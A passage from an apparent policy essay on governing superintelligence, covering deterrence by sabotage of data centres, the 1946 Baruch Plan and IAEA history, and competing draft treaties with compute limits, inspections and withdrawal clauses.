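3. Hackers openly attack data centres and power plants, or delete code.
4. Armed forces attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. The conflict widens to many data centres or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

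Hendrycks and colleagues think defending a data centre would be impractical. A data centre above ground cannot survive a hypersonic missile. One deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders or hackers could still damage it.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. The two work differently:

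| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence that would dominate others |
| Response | Retaliation afterwards | Sabotage beforehand |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Its AI project, and perhaps more |
| What must stay vulnerable | Populations | Data centres |
| How long it must last | Indefinitely | Some years |

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, since a state that could protect itself might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in a similar way not to fortify data centres. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, explain in advance how a conflict would escalate, and let rivals inspect enough to see which projects are harmless. AI inspectors might report only whether a site was breaking the rules, which would ease the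 problem of human inspectors learning too much.

Their evidence that great powers would act is weak. They mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with a preventive nuclear attack, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. States have sabotaged nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

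### The objections to deterrence by sabotage

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state whose project is sabotaged loses roughly what it would have lost by giving the project up, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state and sabotage would cost it 5 in wasted money. It should go ahead unless the chance of sabotage is above 100/105, or about 95%. If other penalties raised the loss from failure to 100, a chance above 50% would be enough to deter it.

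Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't deter. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on defence, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate shows the others what it intends. They also expect the penalties to grow as the conflict escalates. This is reasonable, but it makes MAIM depend on the later, more dangerous steps of the escalation.

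Critics also say that the threshold for sabotage is unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which AI automates AI research, is a definite enough line, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. However, everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a company could automate its research gradually, without clearly crossing the line on any one day.

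AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that a state might miss the change or attack a harmless project by mistake. Suppose that one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that a spy agency flags 90% of the real bids but also 10% of the harmless projects. If the state sabotaged every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless. Inspections that cut false alarms to 1% of harmless projects would raise the share of real bids among those flagged to 83%.

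Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. They are right about the danger, but until inspections are in place, a government that has publicly committed to sabotage may find it harder to wait for better evidence before acting.

Even a state with good intelligence might not be able to stop a fast recursion in time. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections estimate months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. If a state needed three months to detect a recursion and another month to disrupt it, it would have time to stop one that took a year but not one that took three weeks. An earlier line would give states more time, but it would also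 forbid more AI research that is useful and not especially dangerous.

The same uncertainty encourages states to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country such as Russia, with little frontier AI of its own, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. They blame this danger on the AI race and think an agreed sequence of smaller responses would make war less likely. That seems right if both sides interpret the sequence the same way. Sabotage can also backfire. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme.

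In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds, because sabotage may fail and its victim may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage only has to stop the project, so it doesn't matter who gets the blame. That is true of a single act, but the victim may retaliate against the wrong country, which makes what follows harder to control.

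MAIM could probably delay a visible project that took a year or more to become dangerous, but it would be much less reliable against a fast or hidden one. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will lead to a slow recursion supervised by several countries, which would negotiate how to share the benefits. Deterrence would then be a way of reaching joint control of superintelligence, and the states would still have to agree on who controlled it.

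### What could the other states do?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would keep power divided among the few states that can sabotage a great power's data centres. Most governments cannot, so they would depend on rivalry among those that can.

Countries in the chip supply chain have the most leverage. In MacAskill's plan, they would form a coalition before negotiating with the United States. They could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a rival system, as European countries did with Airbus. In return for a share of control, they could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips.

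Such threats lose force over time. The United States would keep the chips it already had, and an embargo would mainly limit how many it could add. In Sytsma's simulations, followers gained much more by acting while the economic gap was still small. Once AI began improving itself, little they did helped. A coalition that waited for proof of an intelligence explosion would probably be too late.

A 2026 proposal would give more states a part in deterrence. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute at a few remote sites, develop the strongest AI there and share it with members for approved uses. It could cut off members that broke the rules. Separately, a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could shut the computers down remotely. As a last resort, states with the means could attack the sites.

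Under this plan, the organisation and states could restrain each other, and states could do so even if a narrow group captured the organisation. That is an improvement on an authority that nobody could stop. But 30 members out of 100 could also threaten a shutdown to win concessions on something else. A shutdown could do severe damage if hospitals and banks were running on the same computers, so the switch should stop the training of new models but leave everyday services running.

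Getting the United States and China to join is harder. Under the plan, France and Britain, which have nuclear weapons, would declare that building very advanced AI outside a common framework threatens their security. They would leave the exact threshold vague and set out responses that start with trade restrictions and could escalate to missile strikes. The early warnings are meant to frighten the leading states into cooperating before anyone has to act on the threats.

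American leaders might not believe that France would attack an ally with a far larger nuclear arsenal over a danger that France could not confirm. If they did believe it, there would be one more state that might attack by mistake. Suppose that each state with a policy of sabotage has an independent 3% chance per year of attacking by mistake. The yearly risk of at least one mistaken attack is 6% with two such states and 14% with five.

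France and Britain could strengthen their position less dangerously by making sure that new technology could not disable their nuclear forces. Countries that have no nuclear weapons and play no part in making chips have worse options. They could buy shares in AI companies if those companies and their governments allowed it, but a shareholder such as Kenya could not stop the US government from taking a company over.

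### Export controls, secrecy and alliances

These disagreements lead to different security policies. Some researchers at RAND would rely less on dominance and sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI systems and what they depend on more resilient, so that attacks achieve less. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds mutual restraint and reassurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

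| | Export controls | Secrecy | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coalition leads (MacAskill) | Cut off states that keep training frontier models | As tight as possible | Bring in the chip-making countries and share control |
| Rivals deter each other (MAIM) | Track chips and keep them from terrorists and rogue states | Tight enough to stop terrorists, but not to hide from great powers | Warn allies as well as rivals which projects are unacceptable |
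| States prepare for shocks (RAND) | Matter less if rivals can live with a gap | Protect systems without hiding their purpose | Help allies to recover from attacks and accidents |

The purpose of export controls depends on whether a large lead is safe. MacAskill wants a large lead so that the coalition can slow down at dangerous moments. Under MAIM, controls that hold China back could give it more reason to sabotage American projects. Hendrycks and colleagues don't fully address this problem. They say superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, yet they also want to stop chips from being smuggled to China, for example through a company in Singapore. They would also make more chips in America, in case China blockades or invades Taiwan.

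The disagreement over secrecy is sharper. MacAskill wants security that can defeat the best foreign spies, so that no one can steal a model and develop it carelessly. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protecting models against well-funded terrorists but not against the most capable states, because a rival that can see into a project has less reason to bomb it. Both positions are sensible if their assumptions hold. A government could tolerate some spying if it expected to share power with a rival, but not if it expected a fast and decisive victory.

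Resilience looks better if leads fade slowly or are not decisive. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares the competition to a marathon, in which each country accumulates the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handled accidents well could beat one that built the best model a few months earlier. But if a lead could be decisive, rivals might see stronger defences around a data centre as preparation for a bid to dominate, and attack it.

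Alliances would need new terms under any of these policies. MacAskill's project would put half of its computers in countries that are partners of the United States, which would make Germany or Japan a target for any state that wanted to stop the project. Their governments would need to know beforehand whether the United States would treat an attack on those computers as an attack on itself. They would also have to decide whether they would ever use their kill switches against the United States, which defends them.

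## What happened when world control was tried for nuclear technology?

In 1946 the United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, offered to give them up if other countries would let an international authority run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The UN General Assembly had already set up an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 countries to discuss such plans, with no votes against. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the American preparations and asked five consultants for a proposal. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in Tennessee, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

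### Why the consultants preferred a monopoly to inspection

The consultants first tried to design a system in which each country ran its own nuclear plants, promised not to build bombs and admitted inspectors. They decided unanimously that it would fail. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, give several reasons:

- Making fuel for power and making material for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so an innocent plant could look much like a guilty one.
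- A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual workers as well as instruments.
- Good scientists would not want to spend their careers policing other people's work, and inspectors who did no research could miss a plant that used a method they had never heard of.
- Each country would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

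The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still have laboratories and power stations that used fuel from the Authority. Inspection would become much simpler, because any national enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its purpose. A global monopoly on frontier AI would simplify inspection in the same way.

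In case the system broke down, the consultants also planned for the Authority to spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could do the same. A later American estimate found that such a seizure might give a country a bomb within a year. Its rivals, however, would have some warning and plants of their own.

Two of the technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in material that would make it very hard to use in a bomb, but this never worked well enough to rely on. They also thought that uranium was scarce enough to control, but *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) points out that geologists had found far more of it by the 1950s. The Authority might therefore have run into serious trouble even if every country had joined. An AI treaty that depended on tamper-proof chips,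 or on chips staying expensive, would carry a similar risk.

### What Baruch and Gromyko proposed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed the plan. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he left more of the mining and refining to private companies, insisted on punishment for violators and wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the start.

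In a speech on 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch proposed that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking an agreement on nuclear control (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported that his plan would have countries ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time, so it alone would have had to destroy any.

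| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that could make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns them | The Authority controls supplies, but companies can mine | States keep them |
| American bombs | Given up at some later stage, with no date | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
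| Punishment | Not specified | Swift and certain, with no veto | Under national law, with the veto kept |

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium supplies before the United States gave up anything of similar value. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn what it wanted and then abandon the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only two bargaining cards were the secrecy of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

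Gromyko's order of steps was no fairer. The United States would have had to give up its bombs within three months, with no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Any agreement between a state that has a weapon and one that doesn't will have this problem, because one side has to go first. Smaller steps can reduce the risk at each stage, but the two sides must still agree on what each step is worth.

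In public, the delegates argued mostly about the veto. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was a waste of time, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to threaten war, and no voting rule would make that decision easier. They were right about great powers, but the veto might have mattered more for smaller countries, since a permanent member could have used it to protect an ally.

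The Soviet position softened in the autumn, after one of the delegation's scientific advisers warned that it seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. By December Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote.

The commission voted on 30 December. Kihss (1946), who covered the meeting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, reported that ten members voted for the American plan and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Britain, France and China were among the ten. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council sent the matter back for more study, and in May 1948 the commission admitted that it had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949,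 and the talks ended that November.

### Why did the plan fail?

The Soviet Union said that the United States wanted to dominate the new Authority. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. The fear was reasonable, because the vote showed how easily Washington could win a majority, and the Authority would have had to recruit many of its experts from the American bomb programme, since few other people had the necessary experience.

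Many American officials also did not want to give up the bomb. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports that the army had discharged nearly 7 million soldiers by April 1946, and atomic weapons seemed a cheap way to make up for the loss. Officials also expected to stay ahead for many years, although two of the government's scientific advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Secrecy made sensible planning harder. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed that the country had 196 bombs, but it had about seven.

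Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, as the historian David Holloway points out in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which discusses newly released papers from Stalin's files. Holloway thinks that Stalin's interest in the negotiations does not show that he wanted an agreement. It made sense for him to criticise the American plan and offer a coherent alternative while his scientists worked. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

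Gromyko's remark supports two explanations, but distrust was only part of the problem. Even if Truman had destroyed every American bomb, his scientists would have known how to build more, while Stalin's scientists would not have. A state that stopped developing frontier AI would keep a similar advantage, because its engineers would remember what they had learned.

Others blame the timing. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, when the two countries were already quarrelling over Iran and Eastern Europe. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but decided it would be political suicide. An earlier approach might have gone better. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating,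 but neither did. By 1946, a few months' difference would probably not have changed Stalin's mind, because his crash programme had begun six months before the spy scandal.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it would have failed even without some of the causes. They doubt that better diplomacy would have saved it, but think it might have survived if, for example, Stalin had died in 1945, the two sides had been equally strong militarily, or fear of an arms race had been much greater. The evidence for Soviet determination and American reluctance seems strongest, and Baruch's vanity probably mattered least. But this is a single case, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

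Realists can cite most of this history in their favor. The leading state wanted to keep its lead until the end, and its rival refused an agreement that would fix it in second place, as the theory of relative gains would predict. Supporters of a global body can reply that less than a year after Hiroshima, a plan that would normally have sounded utopian was the official policy of the most powerful country in the world. Zaidi and Dafoe draw the lesson for AI that a sufficiently disruptive technology can make radical proposals politically possible, but that the support may be brief and partly cynical.

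### The weaker agency that followed

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. His proposal led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency now has about 180 members and, unlike the Authority proposed in the 1946 plan, does not own the world's mines or enrichment plants. Its inspectors mainly check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the agency can report violations to the Security Council.

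In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. They regularly visited the country's main nuclear site while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings there and elsewhere. The consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors would overlook new methods of enriching uranium, but one method that inspectors missed in Iraq dated from the Manhattan Project, and most experts thought it obsolete. After the Gulf War, the agency got wider powers to look for undeclared sites, in countries that accepted those powers.

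In 1992 inspectors in North Korea found that the country's plutonium did not match its declarations, and their agency reported this to the Security Council the following year. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The inspectors' findings gave other governments more than a decade of warning, but those governments could not agree on a way to stop the programme without consequences they considered unacceptable.

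The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets only those members that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep nuclear weapons. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise to negotiate towards disarmament but have no deadline. Of the UN's 193 members, only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the treaty.

Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there could be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Supporters of global institutions can reasonably argue that an unequal treaty and a weak agency achieved much more than the ambitious plan that failed. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the similar lesson that targeted enforcement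 may be far more feasible for superintelligence than a single powerful monopoly.

It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the treaty. Germany and Japan had American protection, and American pressure helped to end weapons programmes in Taiwan and South Korea. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, before either had joined the treaty. Civilian help also sometimes backfired, as when India used a reactor from Canada to make the plutonium for its first test in 1974. Still, a government that gives up the bomb wants to know that its neighbours have too, and IAEA inspections help it check, even when other pressures explain its decision.

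The treaty did little to restrain the leading nuclear powers. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing for more than 15 years after the treaty took effect, reaching about 70,000 in 1986. It is now about 12,000, and Russia and the United States hold nearly nine-tenths of that. An AI treaty modeled on this one might do as little to restrain the American and Chinese projects.

Even a treaty of that kind may be premature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. The United States and China have no comparable understanding of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

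### How much does AI resemble nuclear technology?

Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where AI is different, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, gives reasons to avoid plans that lock in one country's lead, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study the history, but they don't help predict whether a global AI body would work. The differences between AI and nuclear technology matter for that prediction.

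Governments controlled nuclear technology in the 1940s, whereas private companies develop most frontier AI. In 1946, American negotiators offered to hand over plants and bombs that their government owned. A president who promised to hand over the leading AI models would first have to take them from companies, which could sue, lobby Congress or move some of their work abroad. Congress did put the country's fissionable material under government ownership in July 1946, but there was hardly any nuclear industry to object.

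The commercial value of AI makes limits more expensive. No country had a nuclear power station in 1946, so a ban on national enrichment plants would have taken away only future profits. A ban on larger training runs would hurt existing companies and their investors immediately. But AI's commercial value also gives a global body more to offer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with civilian nuclear technology, but only about 30 countries have nuclear power stations. Access to frontier AI would be useful to almost every government, and a company can provide it over the internet.

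Inspection is harder to compare. Many of the works in Hatz's review treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium, since both are physical and come from relatively few suppliers. But hidden chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nuclear technology has no equivalent of releasing a model's weights. Baker (2023), also in the review, is more hopeful. He thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. That seems plausible for large new training runs, but not for models that have already leaked.

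After Hiroshima, American and Soviet leaders could see that the atomic bomb was powerful, and this made them want it more. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin did not seem to fear either the bomb's destructive power or an arms race, and that most American policymakers were not looking more than about ten years ahead. This weakens the contrast drawn by Chatham House and several scholars in the review, who think Hiroshima created an agreement about the danger that AI still lacks. A disaster that showed how powerful AI had become could lead governments to restrain it, but it could also lead them to build more.

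## How does the choice between these positions change an AI treaty?

The United States and China could agree that superintelligence is too dangerous to build and still spend years arguing over a treaty. They would have to settle who votes, who may enter a military data centre and how a member can leave. A cosmopolitan and a realist would write each of these clauses differently. The two governments would also have to decide whether one institution should carry out all of the treaty's tasks.

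### One institution or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp looked for an answer in the history of other treaties. Centralisation is a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most international trade, whereas hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment.

A central institution has more power. Environmental negotiators, for example, have avoided trade measures because they feared a clash with the WTO. Separate treaties can also work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to correct this. A single institution is also cheaper to take part in, which matters most to poor states and campaign groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

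But large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while the 125 parties to the talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on 38%. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target, and its failure could discredit better proposals. Treaties that include more states also tend to have weaker rules. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States has since left it twice.

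In "forum shopping", states take an issue to whichever institution suits them, and the effects depend on who does it. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines also gave up on a slow forum and helped produce the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

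Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and they recommend monitoring whether existing institutions coordinate. Their work predates ChatGPT and covers AI uses from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons. The case for a common rule is stronger for frontier AI alone, because a laboratory that could move to the country with the loosest limit would make every other country's limit less effective. Separate agreements may also be slow to combine, as trade agreements took decades to merge into the WTO.

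Governments could also centralise some tasks and not others. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divide the work between four institutions:

- A commission would report on what scientists know about AI's risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. It would have little research to draw on, and governments might politicise it.
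- A governance organisation would set safety standards, help states to adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. It would struggle to attract members and to keep up with the technology.
- A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, much as the partnership Gavi supplies vaccines. Some users could misuse the same systems, and many countries lack the infrastructure to benefit.
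- A safety project would give leading researchers compute and access to models. Companies might refuse the access, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.

Sceptics could accept different proposals depending on why they are sceptical. Realists should have little trouble accepting the commission, because a state can read a report without trusting anyone. They could also accept a safety project if it did not reveal how to build stronger systems. Someone who shares Carr's suspicion of great powers might like the Collaborative best and distrust the commission, since whoever chooses the scientists has some influence over which risks they study.

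People who fear a global tyranny could accept all four institutions that Ho and colleagues propose, provided that no single one both built the strongest AI and controlled everyone else's chips. Ho and colleagues assign those two powers to different institutions. However, several of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and a company might prefer an organisation that sets standards to one that can stop its training runs. A treaty that limits frontier AI also needs someone to monitor compliance, which is the task that realists trust least.

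### Three proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty in fifteen articles. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers AI companies far from knowing how to build superintelligence safely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the provisions of a "conditional" treaty, which would let development continue unless auditors found an unacceptable risk. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion article in the magazine Persuasion that leaves most of the clauses open.

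The limits below count the arithmetical operations that a computer performs to train a model.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²² | Audits above a threshold that safety institutes choose | No number |
| Membership | Open to all, with the US and China in the lead | Must include the US and China | Willing countries, with the US acting first at home |
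| Decision rule | Consensus of a council that starts as the US and China | Safety institutes judge the models; no voting rule | Not stated |
| Inspection | Constant monitoring of declared sites; surprise inspections elsewhere if the council agrees | Routine or surprise inspections, perhaps by an international body | "Trust but verify", helped by satellites and a narrow chip supply chain |
| Penalties | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage, military strikes | States must pause dangerous projects; no penalty if they refuse | Export controls, sanctions, intelligence cooperation |
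| Withdrawal | A year's notice, and the state gives up its AI chips | Not stated | Not stated |

The limit of 10²⁴ is deliberately low. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" only at ten times that limit. Scher and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous system. Every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site within 120 days. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, since these would let people build stronger systems without crossing the limit. It treats any unauthorised training above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended.

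The United States and China would have great power over other countries. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a general-purpose model with 10²³ operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve it in writing. The council could also amend the treaty for all members without their vote. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects the existing balance of power and that a small council can react quickly.

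A government could accept the compute limits in the MIRI draft without accepting its hierarchy. Another version, *Article III* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, creates a conference of all the parties, which sets general policy and elects the council.

The weakest clause in the MIRI draft is probably the one on surprise inspections, known as challenge inspections. Any member can request one, but the council must agree unanimously, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Even with that rule, no member has ever requested one. The draft partly makes up for the veto by having both powers gather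 their own intelligence and by monitoring declared sites continuously, but a state that wanted to cheat would do so at an undeclared site.

If a member had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, it could sabotage the project, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the site. The council would review the action, though possibly only afterwards, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. These terms are close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction written into a treaty. Abecassis, a co-author, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals, which a realist would find more familiar than a world authority.

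The promise not to retaliate is hard to believe. If American missiles destroyed a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government would be under strong pressure to respond, even if it had signed the treaty. The legal basis for such a strike is also doubtful. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers cases where "an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not one.

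Scholefield and colleagues ask for much less. Governments would let national AI safety institutes set the threshold and examine the inner workings of models above it. Private auditors could check the companies' security and management. If AI turned out to be safe, countries would have given up far less under this treaty than under a ban, and governments are more likely to sign it.

The proposal is less clear about what would happen when an institute could not tell whether a model was safe. Under one sentence, institutes should be convinced that the risk is acceptable, so the project would stop until the developer convinced them. Under the next, states should pause development if the institutes find an unacceptable risk, so the project could continue until someone proved the danger. Inconclusive assessments could be common, because the UK's institute has said its tests cannot certify that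 a system is safe.

The proposal also doesn't specify what happens if two institutes disagree. Tests that need security clearance may be possible only in the country that built the model, so an American institute would judge American models and a Chinese institute would judge Chinese ones. Each government would then depend on its rival's officials to admit that one of their own country's leading models was dangerous. A realist might sign this treaty because it requires so little, but would not rely on it.

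Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban because so few companies make the necessary chips and machines, and satellites can see the data centres. His earlier draft with Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), put the threshold at 10²¹, a thousandth of the limit in the MIRI draft, and would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Other proposals go as high as 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times higher, so negotiators could spend much of their time choosing the number.

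He compares the ban to nuclear deterrence, but deterrence left the United States and the Soviet Union with tens of thousands of warheads, whereas he wants nobody to have superintelligence. His better argument is that no country has an interest in building something that could overpower its own security forces. If governments believed this, they would have little reason to cheat, and the missing clauses would matter less.

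### The same clauses from two points of view

Realism describes how states behave without prescribing their goals, so the "realist" column below shows what a government might write into a treaty if it expected its rivals to put their own security first.

| Clause | Cosmopolitan version | Realist version |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | One limit for everyone, with extra help for poorer states to use what it permits | A number that each side can check for itself, at a level that does not shift the balance between them |
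| Membership | Every state | The few states that could build frontier AI, with chip controls for the rest |
| Decisions | A majority of states that also represents a majority of people | American and Chinese consent |
| Inspection | International staff inspect unless a large majority objects | Satellites and spies first, with inspectors only at agreed sites |
| Penalties | One scale for all members, after independent judges have ruled | Each side may stop complying or disable the offending project |
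| Withdrawal | Long notice, with the limit in force until the end | Short notice, for reasons that the state judges for itself |
| Military projects | Included, with strict secrecy rules for inspectors | Exempt, unless the rival's projects are equally open |
| Benefits | Every state has a right to use permitted AI | Rewards for states whose cooperation matters |

Cosmopolitans and realists would agree most easily on having a numerical limit. Cosmopolitans like one because it applies to everyone, and realists like one because it leaves less room for a rival's judgement. They could still disagree about the level, because a given limit could benefit one state more than its rivals.

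The MIRI draft has a cosmopolitan aim, to protect everyone alive, and mostly realist clauses, but its withdrawal clause fits neither position. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea did. A state that left the MIRI agreement would have to wait a year and hand over or disable its larger clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The United States, which has the most chips to lose, would probably refuse to sign such a clause. If it signed and later decided to leave without complying, the other members would struggle to take the chips without a war.

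A milder clause might work better. The departing state could keep its chips, but the limit would stay in force during the year's notice and inspectors would stay in the data centres. The other states would have a year to negotiate or prepare, and the departing state would keep most of its bargaining power. This would not stop a determined state, but a stricter clause would not stop it either if the state refused to sign.

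The decision rule also allows a compromise. Raising the compute limit would put everyone at risk, so the treaty could allow an increase only if the United States, China and a majority of the other members agree. The United States and China would each keep a veto over any increase. If both wanted a higher limit and the others refused, the two could leave the treaty together, but they would have to do so openly, which is harder than amending it in a council of two.

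### Exemptions for national security

Governments that have written binding rules on AI have exempted much of their own most sensitive work. Under the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely, as well as most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

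The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company does the work. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company built a system for an army and later sold it to hospitals, the Act would apply to the hospital version.

Both exemptions exist for sensible reasons. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Council of Europe works on human rights and democracy, not arms control. In a treaty to limit frontier AI, however, the same words would exempt the projects that rival states fear most. A military with 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft, in about 23 days. A government could also exempt a company's laboratory by declaring it a defence project.

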